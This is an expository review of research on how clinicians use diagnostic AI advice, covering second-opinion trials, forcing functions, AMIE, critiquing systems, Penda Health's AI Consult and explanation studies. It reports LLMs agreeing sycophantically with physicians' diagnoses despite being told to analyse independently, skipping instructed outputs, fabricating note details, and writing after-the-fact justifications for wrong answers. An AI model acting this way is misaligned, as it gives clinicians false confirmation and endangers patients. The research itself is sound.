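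The 43 participants were much more willing to revise their answers than the veterinary radiologists were. Fourteen of them never asked the software anything after pasting in their answers, and all 14 still changed something. The criticism of their diagnoses may have persuaded them, or the format may have made revision easy, since adding a next step to a list is a smaller concession than withdrawing a finding.

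For the design of second opinions, the trial's most important result is that the software did not reliably analyse the case independently of the physician. *From Tool to Teammate*, the trial's preprint by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), quotes the instruction telling the software to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". The researchers compared 29 cases from each group, matched so that both sets covered the same patients. In the second-opinion group, the software's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When the software had seen only the case, its list included all three of a second-opinion physician's diagnoses in 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

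Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users, which may come partly from training that rewards answers people like. This could seriously mislead a doctor. If he commits to Crohn's disease and the software lists it because he did, he will mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said that seeing the software's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list. The comparison is limited because it was made on a small sample after the trial had ended, and because the software listed five diagnoses, so it could include the physician's three and still rank one of its own first.

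Anchoring by the software is easier to prevent than anchoring by people, because a designer can withhold the physician's answer from the software. The record system could send it only the case, store its analysis, and give both sets of answers to a separate comparison step. Some participants took the first of these steps by accident when they ignored the protocol and pasted in only the case. Instructing the software is a weaker safeguard, because it also left out the comparison table its instructions called for in 10% of second-opinion cases.

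The second-opinion order took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, 30 patients would add 46 minutes to a doctor's day, though ordinary cases would probably need less writing than these. It is unclear whether using an LLM saves time at all. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the three studies that had measured this and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

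### Cognitive forcing functions

A required first answer is one example of a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose without a computer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 lay people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, advised them in one of three ways:

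- Participants answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the system was processing the image.
- Participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

Others received the same advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the system's confidence, and some had no advice.

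When the system was wrong, people choosing which ingredient to remove followed its advice 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing function. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing function. People without any advice picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

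The forcing functions did not raise overall accuracy. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing function and 56% without. Because the system was right about three meals in four, these figures imply that people with a forcing function did somewhat worse when the advice was good, getting roughly 67% of those meals right, compared with 72% without. The forcing functions seem to have made people more cautious about all advice as well as better at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a required first answer to a delay or a button.

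Users found the forcing designs more complex. Across all the designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose its software by surveying users might pick the one that protects them least from wrong advice. Users can still accept a forcing design. About 95% of physicians in both of Everett's groups, including the one that had to answer first, said they would use the tool in their daily work. However, they had volunteered for a study of AI and had no patients waiting.

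Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing functions helped high and low scorers about equally to pick the right ingredient. On the full task, which also required picking the best replacement, high scorers went from 2% correct to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit of an interface that makes people pause seems to depend on how they use the pause, especially when the task is harder.

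Choosing ingredients is very different from diagnosis, and these participants had no professional experience to draw on. But the studies by Fogliato and Everett fit the same pattern, since in both, answering first made people no more accurate than seeing the advice from the start. A forcing function should help most when the advice is often wrong in ways the user can detect. When the adviser is very accurate, the same caution causes more errors than it prevents.

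### When the AI takes the history

In all of these experiments, the human at least looked at the case. Google has tested software that interviews the patient, reasons about the findings and drafts conclusions for a physician to approve. This is the most complete form of giving the advice first, because the physician has no contact with the patient before seeing the assessment.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, Google's LLM system for medical conversation. It interviews the patient by text and must not offer any diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then writes a note containing the patient's account, the objective findings, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note and message next to the interview transcript on one screen, edits them,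 and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to follow the same rule against giving advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the drafts without knowing whether a person or the software had written them. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning signs on a prepared list, while the two groups of clinicians asked about 40% and 52%. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the other clinicians. The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job without training in it, so they probably do better in their ordinary work.

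The reviewers added little to AMIE's diagnoses. They approved its message in 93% of scenarios, sometimes after editing it. Their edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13. They improved the human clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 17% to 20% of scenarios. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this could be regression towards the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse. The reviewers and the independent raters may also have had different ideas of what the note was for.

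The reviewers did better at checking facts. According to Vedadi and colleagues, they consistently corrected statements that the software had made up or misremembered. Such errors can affect the diagnosis. One of AMIE's notes left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, partly for that reason, treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch such a mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, but the transcript has no answers to questions that AMIE never asked.

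The reviewer is more passive than INTERNIST-I's user in gathering findings and forming hypotheses, because that user had examined the patient and chosen which findings to enter. But the reviewer has more power at the end of the case, since INTERNIST-I's user could not edit a conclusion or stop the program from building on it. The reviewer therefore has authority over the answer but very little independent basis for using it. Some reviewers complained that they could not contact the patient directly, which suggests that they noticed they lacked this basis. Reviewing took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study, partly because the reviewer did not talk to the patient.

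In a more recent study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 real patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every conversation for safety and never had to stop one. A different clinician, due to see the patient, received the transcript and a summary that included AMIE's list of possible diagnoses, then conducted the visit as usual.

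Clinicians said that their visits shifted from gathering data to verifying it. They had a larger role than approving a draft, because they could examine the patient and ask anything AMIE had missed. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read AMIE's output, the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In another 16, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read it before the visit, so they presumably took the history as usual. Physicians who had supervised the conversations warned of over-reliance and diagnostic anchoring.

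The study could not measure that anchoring, because every patient spoke to AMIE first. This order also makes the comparison between AMIE and the clinicians hard to interpret. Independent physicians rated their lists of diagnoses as similar in quality, but most of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before making their own. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, but in 52 of the 98 cases analysed, no test had confirmed that diagnosis, and it came from the records of clinicians who might have been following AMIE. Google is working with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, on a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. A comparison group would help if its clinicians reached their diagnoses without seeing the software's.

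A clinic could try to restore some independence by giving the clinician the patient's history but withholding the list of diagnoses until after the examination. This would help only partly. AMIE chooses its questions according to the diseases it is considering, so the history already reflects its hypotheses. In the Boston study, it also told patients about the possible diagnoses. Clinicians were pleased that these patients arrived with a coherent story, but a patient who has spent three days thinking about Crohn's disease may describe her pain differently, so the advice could influence even the history the clinician takes.

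The software may soon collect more of the evidence that Miller thought only an examining clinician could provide. Palepu (2026), a research lead at Google, announced in August that AMIE could hold video consultations, interpret the video and audio, and guide patients through a physical examination. Google's tests used simulated patients. The Decoder reported that in a simulated test of a related Google DeepMind system, experienced doctors were still better at identifying critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. A physician who only approves the software's drafts never examines the patient, and can look for warning signs only in what the software recorded.

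## Advice that criticises the clinician's own diagnosis or plan

In a critiquing system, the clinician states a diagnosis or plan and the software then comments on it. This reverses the roles in AMIE, where a physician checks and approves the software's drafts. Clinicians in the second-opinion group of Everett's trial also answered first, but the software in that trial produced a full analysis of every case, while a critiquing system comments only on differences that matter.

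Suppose the doctor in the emergency department is thinking of the sister's illness. He records "probable Crohn's disease", prescribes a painkiller and refers the patient to a bowel clinic for next week. The software makes its own assessment from the findings he entered, including the pain that began at the navel that morning and then moved. It puts appendicitis first, lists a pregnancy outside the womb as a possibility, and recommends a pregnancy test and a scan tonight. It then compares this assessment with the doctor's and finds four differences: the diagnosis, the missing pregnancy test, the missing scan and the choice of painkiller.

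Next, the software has to pick out the differences that matter. The choice of painkiller is a matter of preference, so the software leaves it out. The other three differences could delay an operation that the patient needs, so it shows the doctor a short message: pain that moves within a day suggests appendicitis, nobody has ruled out a pregnancy, and next week is too late if either is the cause. He can change his plan or keep it. If he had originally entered appendicitis, a pregnancy test and a scan, he would have seen no message.

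### From issuing plans to criticising them

Perry Miller built an early critiquing system called ATTENDING. An anaesthetist entered a plan for a patient's anaesthetic, and the program commented on it. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Perry Miller objected that programs which simulate a physician's decisions end up telling physicians how to practise. Randolph Miller, who worked on INTERNIST-I, made a similar complaint with Masarie in 1990.

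Anaesthesia suits critiquing because several plans may be acceptable for the same patient, each with its own risks. For example, putting a patient to sleep quickly lowers the chance that stomach contents will reach the lungs, but it can strain a weak heart. ATTENDING's critique centred on such trade-offs, which a program that gave only the best plan might have hidden. A companion paper, *ATTENDING*, suggested only that the approach "may prove more acceptable clinically". In 1983 the program was still an experimental aid for teaching trainees, so it provides little evidence about patient care.

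ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that advised on chemotherapy, at first proposed treatment plans. Doctors in the oncology clinic began using it for some of their patients in May 1981. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* (1984) describes the routine. After examining the patient, the doctor spent five to seven minutes filling in an on-screen version of the clinic's usual form. By then the program had generally worked out a treatment, which the doctor could accept or change.

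The doctors were annoyed that the program interrupted them with questions that were not on the form, and that they had to justify even minor changes to its doses, such as a slight adjustment to suit the size of the pills. The developers moved the extra questions to a later part of the form and made them optional. They also asked the oncologists on their team to set a range of insignificant changes for each drug, and the program stopped querying changes within it.

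A critiquing system needs ranges like these to decide which differences matter. In 1983 Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN to criticise the doctor's own plan and to give advice only on request. The program could use the same knowledge of chemotherapy to propose a plan or to criticise one. But it now had to explain its objections to the doctor's plan, whereas before, even a doctor who knew the treatment rules well had to defend departures from the program's.

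Chemotherapy made the comparison fairly easy because a written protocol specified most of the treatment, but diagnosis has no such document. NESTOR, another Stanford program of the period, could criticise and compare the user's proposed diagnoses, according to a progress report by Shortliffe, but it covered only disorders that raise blood calcium. HyperCritic, the subject of a thesis by van der Lei (1991), based its critiques on records that doctors already kept on a computer. This removed the extra typing that had discouraged them from using earlier programs, and the main modern test of critiquing works the same way.

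### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship, and they treat patients of all ages for all kinds of complaints. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which at first used an LLM to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI that OpenAI funded, reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions.

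The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the notes, the tests or the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far and returns one of three signals:

- A green tick means that it found no concerns.
- A yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a safety-critical problem. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

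Penda first tried running the review when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking them back. A critique therefore has to arrive after the clinician has formed a plan but before anyone has acted on it. In a short visit, that window may last only seconds.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the new version. The study covered 20,589 visits with AI Consult and 18,990 without, between 30 January and 18 April 2025. For clinicians without access, the software ran unseen and logged the alerts it would have raised. A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about AI Consult then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates below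 are approximate and are calculated from the other two columns.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits per error avoided | Error rate without | Error rate with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 57% | 49% |

These are useful gains, although the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with AI Consult. The raters saw only the written record, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than chance about whether it contained an error. AI Consult also encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, which had a median length of 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. If a clinician asked the right question but didn't record the answer,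 a rater could think the question was never asked, so part of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. This seems most likely for history-taking, which improved the most.

Patients in the AI Consult group did not report clearly better results. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of this group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' later behaviour is also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had been given the medicines they came for.

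In the first weeks, most clinicians seemed to ignore the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that could not see the alerts. Penda responded with one-to-one coaching, colleagues who promoted the tool, and figures showing each clinician how often they left visits "in red" compared with their peers. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20%, while in the other group it stayed at 40%. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda had also fixed delays that made the alerts arrive too late. Acting on the alerts took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it.

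### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested version 2.0 of AI Consult, again with GPT-4o, and call the tool in the earlier study "almost identical". Their trial began four days after the first study ended, in the same 15 clinics and one more. Korom and Kiptinness worked on both studies, but the Gates Foundation funded the trial and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. The two studies are therefore separate tests of one product in one organisation. Unlike the first study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, which is an important difference.

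The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. They followed up patients by telephone for 14 days to find treatment failures, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for instance, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other.

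The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even reducing errors would change few outcomes within two weeks. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require a trial with more than 100,000 patients.

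Six family physicians also reviewed 2,000 of the records. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This supports the earlier finding but has the same weakness, because these reviewers were also judging written records. Prescribing habits seemed harder to change. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics in the AI Consult group and 79% in the other group, even though Korom and colleagues use unnecessary antibiotics to illustrate a helpful red alert.

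The first study may have made an effect harder to detect in the second. Many of the same clinicians presumably took part in both, so some of those working without AI Consult in the second study would have used it for the previous 11 weeks. If they had learned anything from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

### Thin records, borrowed assumptions and green ticks

A critiquing system needs a plan that is specific enough to criticise. If the clinician writes only "abdominal pain, review next week", the software has little to compare with its own assessment. In three of the 12 patient safety reports in the first Penda study, AI Consult could not have helped because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. Some clinicians also habitually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines.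 A clinician with no idea what is wrong may need help most, but has no diagnosis to submit. AI Consult partly avoids this problem by commenting on the history before the clinician has entered a diagnosis.

The software may also adopt the clinician's assumptions. ONCOCIN worked out its own treatment from the patient's data, whereas the prompt that Korom and colleagues describe asks GPT-4o for a colour, a reason and a suggested action, but not for its own diagnosis. If the emergency doctor has entered "pain for several weeks" and "Crohn's disease", the two are consistent, so the review may well come back green. Everett's trial gives some reason to worry about this, because the software was much more likely to list a physician's diagnoses after being given them. A designer could reduce the risk by having the model record a diagnosis from the history before the clinician enters one. That would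 not correct the duration of the pain, which came from the record.

A clinician may take the absence of an alert as approval. An early version of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problem, and clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick so that they could move on. This solved the delay, but it also meant that clinicians saw a sign that all was well where before they had seen no comment.

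The green signal was not very reliable. The physician raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last review of the diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last review of the treatment was green. These figures include visits in which the clinician could not see the signals, so they measure how well the signals predicted errors, not how many errors the tick caused. Errors in diagnosis and treatment were much more common when the last signal was red. For the choice of tests, the signals had almost no value for predicting errors, since the raters found errors in 31% of green visits and 29% of red ones.

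### Alert fatigue

People who see too many alerts, especially unimportant ones, start to dismiss them without much thought. Penda encountered this problem, called alert fatigue, during testing. Acknowledging one red pop-up could trigger a new review of a section the clinician had not finished, which produced another pop-up. Red alerts also appeared too often for details missing from the history. The requests for these details were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required too drastic a change in how clinicians worked, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Even in the finished study, AI Consult returned about seven and a half responses per visit, counting green ticks.

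In the later trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them.

| Red alerts reviewed | Share |
|---|---|
| **Quality of the advice** | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |
| **Clinician's response** | |
| Followed fully | 19.5% |
| Followed partly | 57.3% |
| Not followed | 23.2% |

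The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians had fully followed only 195 alerts, so in at least 521 of those 716 cases they must have set aside some or all of the advice. Under-reliance was therefore a much bigger problem here than over-reliance, and it can be fatal. During the first month of the 2025 study, AI Consult produced several red alerts about an infant with a low oxygen level, who later died. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not always appear at that stage.

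Clinicians had ignored even more of the advice from the first version. In Agweyu and colleagues' *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians had changed nothing in 62% of them after receiving the advice. This was sometimes fortunate, because the reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8% of the records. Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from the same version and found none. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

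Dismissing a red alert was not always careless either. In the 2025 study, the raters found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits where the diagnosis was left in red. The trial's panel approved of a much larger share of alerts, but an alert can be sensible even if the diagnosis is right, for example when it advises rechecking a patient's oxygen. Still, a clinician who stops for each alert about a diagnosis and usually finds no error will probably learn to dismiss them without checking.

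Raising the threshold would reduce needless alerts, but more errors would then pass with a yellow bell or a green tick, falsely reassuring the clinician. Avoiding this trade-off would require software that is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and newer models than GPT-4o may well be. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and slower reasoning models would have delayed the alerts.

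### Control, and drafts written for the software

AI Consult gives clinicians the control Randolph Miller wanted them to have, but only at the beginning and end of a case. They form the first opinion and make the final decision, which is much more than INTERNIST-I allowed. In between, the software controls when comments appear and what they cover, and a red pop-up stops clinicians' work until they acknowledge it.

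The first version was closer to what Miller had asked for, because clinicians chose when to consult it and which part of the visit it should review, although they used it less. According to Agweyu and colleagues' summary, *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which drew on 42 Penda staff, found that clinical officers thought AI Consult preserved their autonomy. But that study covered February to October 2024, when the tool commented only on request. Penda gave up some of the clinicians' control so that the advice would reach those who had not asked for it, much as Miller later did with WizOrder.

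Penda's management further limited clinicians' control by measuring how often each one left a visit in red and comparing them with their colleagues. This measure did not distinguish a clinician who had read an alert and rejected it for a good reason from one who had not read it. One clinician complained that AI Consult raised a red alert about injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The clinician was free to give the injection, but doing so would have counted against them. Miller had considered how much control the program should leave to the user, but not the possibility that an employer would track how often the user disagreed with it.

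Clinicians who expect a review might also take less care over their first attempt and leave the software to find the mistakes. The 2025 study found no sign of this. Among clinicians with AI Consult, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was red at its first review fell from 45% to 35%. In the other group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. The fall appeared both in the first review of treatment and in the history alone, so better histories leading to better treatment cannot fully explain it.

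Clinicians may also have learned to write in a way that avoided pop-ups. The researchers had two other OpenAI models rate the records, and the models' ratings showed a larger improvement than the physicians' did. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% in the models' ratings, compared with 13% in the physicians', and history-taking errors fell by 46%, compared with 32%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM may rate notes more favourably if they were written under another LLM's supervision. Alternatively, the models may have rated more consistently than the physicians and so detected more of a real improvement. Their ratings agreed with the physicians' more often than the physicians agreed with one another. Penda could have tested whether clinicians were learning or writing for the software by switching the alerts off for some of those who had used them, and having someone observe the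 visits as well as read the notes.

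## Explanations, citations and evidence for and against each diagnosis

AI Consult gave a reason with its warnings, but clinicians still set aside a lot of advice that reviewers considered sound. Many developers still hope that seeing an adviser's reasons will let clinicians tell good advice from bad. Physicians want reasons too. Those interviewed for *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) all emphasised the process of inquiry behind a diagnosis and judged an LLM's analysis of a case partly by how coherent that process was.

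Reasons can help a doctor in this way only if they are more convincing for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. The doctor must also have time to check them. Suppose the LLM in the emergency department suggests Crohn's disease because the patient has had pain for several weeks. The doctor heard her say that it began that morning, so he can reject the reason at once. If the LLM cites a long guideline on Crohn's disease instead, he may need ten minutes to read it, and he will find nothing wrong with it, because the mistake is in the scribe's note.

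People may skip such checks deliberately. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) summarises a theory by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which users weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they expect to gain from it.

### Heatmaps and written explanations

Before LLMs, developers often explained image software with a heatmap, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition. An AI model rated the same three possibilities, and about half of the clinicians also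 saw heatmaps. In some cases the researchers used deliberately biased models. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
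|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the points lost to the biased models, and even that could be due to chance. They did show the models' faults, by highlighting features that had nothing to do with pneumonia, such as low bone density in the oldest patients. But even an accurate explanation is no use to someone who cannot interpret it. The clinicians had to work out what a highlighted bone implied about the model, and nearly 67% of them had not known that models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive.

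A smaller experiment also found little benefit from highlighting. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The second increase was not statistically significant.

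Written explanations are easier to understand. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or a written explanation. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. Those who then saw only the prediction and confidence improved by about 26 percentage points, and those who also saw a written explanation improved by about 18, though this difference could be due to chance.

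Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But the physicians were right about only one case in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not fall much. It could fall further among members of the public, who were right about 70% of the time without AI on an easier task, telling melanoma from harmless moles. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. When they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6 points respectively. The explanations therefore made people follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

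This is unsurprising given how the researchers produced the explanations. One model made the diagnosis and another, GPT-4V, wrote reasons for it even when it was wrong. When the first model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the two halves of the mole did not match. An LLM that explains its own answer may also justify it after the fact. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 showing that an LLM's written reasoning can do this and leave out the information that produced the answer. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

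Written explanations did clearly help the primary care physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely than it had without AI. That could benefit patients, since a doctor who knows a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation ought to be easier to check than an explanation, because it points to a text that the LLM did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, a system that searches medical texts and gives an LLM the most relevant passages to answer from. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's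 answer, and could then change their own.

Across the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The published counts imply that CORA's answer had matched the physician's original answer in six of those 23 cases, so wrong advice cannot explain those six changes. The counts also imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers.

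Chanda and colleagues then calculated RAIR, the share of wrong answers that physicians corrected after right advice, and RSR, the share of right answers they kept despite wrong advice.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 64.3% (110 of 171) |
| RSR | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 64.6% (31 of 48) |

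The physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but in only 2 of 25 cases without such a citation.

Accepting a supported answer was still a sensible policy. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 supported cases in the table (84%), compared with 50 of the 75 unsupported cases (67%). The physicians' ratings were therefore some guide to whether CORA was right, but a weaker one than they seem to have assumed. The physicians were also too cautious overall. They rejected right advice in 61 cases in which they had first been wrong, and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 17.

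The ratings may not have caused any of this. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those the answer had already persuaded may have judged the citations generously. Physicians who were unsure of a question may also have been both easier to persuade and worse at judging the evidence. The RSR of 34.8% comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. Because everyone saw citations, the study cannot show whether physicians would have kept more right answers without them. To find out, Chanda and colleagues propose randomly pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, merely match its topic, or contradict it.

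The physicians probably checked the evidence more carefully than a busy doctor would, because they had to rate every passage and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences. Even so, a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should indicate whether a source establishes an answer or only matches its subject, and warn users when its search has found little. CORA already produced the information for such a warning. On more than half of the questions in the full collection, it did not find evidence that it classed as sufficient within three rounds of searching. The researchers left those questions out of the physicians' test, so wrong answers with weak citations may be more common in ordinary use.

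### Showing each step of the work

Some LLMs, often called agentic AI, search the literature, run calculations and examine parts of an image while they work, and display each step. Seeing these steps can be very useful. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of a young woman with poorly controlled asthma and a dangerously fast heartbeat. The system first chose adenosine, the standard drug, then looked up its safety in asthma and switched to verapamil. A physician could quickly check the safety information that led to the switch.

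Yan and colleagues had three physicians rank three AI answers to each of 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o. The researchers counted a wrong answer ranked first as over-reliance, and a right answer ranked second or third as aversion.

| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers ranked first) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
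| Aversion (share of right answers not ranked first) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

Yan and colleagues report a significant improvement when they combine aversion and over-reliance errors, but nearly all of it comes from reduced aversion. The difference in over-reliance is small enough to be due to chance. Showing the steps seems to have made physicians more willing to accept good answers without making them much better at rejecting bad ones.

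Even the fall in aversion is doubtful, because physicians had to rank one answer first. If all three answers were right, the two ranked lower still counted as aversion, and if all three were wrong, the physician had to "over-rely" on one. The physicians also made no diagnoses of their own, so the study shows which outputs they preferred but cannot show whether any output would have changed their minds.

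Physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 265 cases, although its final answer was right in only 110. They must therefore have preferred its reasoning in at least 155 of the 205 cases it got wrong. Their most common reason for trusting it, given in 45% of the cases where they preferred it, was that it cited literature or guidelines. When they rejected its reasoning, the most common reason was that it went round in circles, and the next was that it misapplied evidence it had found. Physicians can recognise bad reasoning when it rambles, but they have more trouble spotting mistakes that are concise and well sourced.

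### Evidence without a recommendation

Heatmaps, citations and visible steps explain an answer that the software has already given. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) proposed that the software should usually give no answer. He describes two imaginary friends: Bluster, who always announces the best decision and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are proposing and gives you the evidence for and against it. At one of his talks, three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster.

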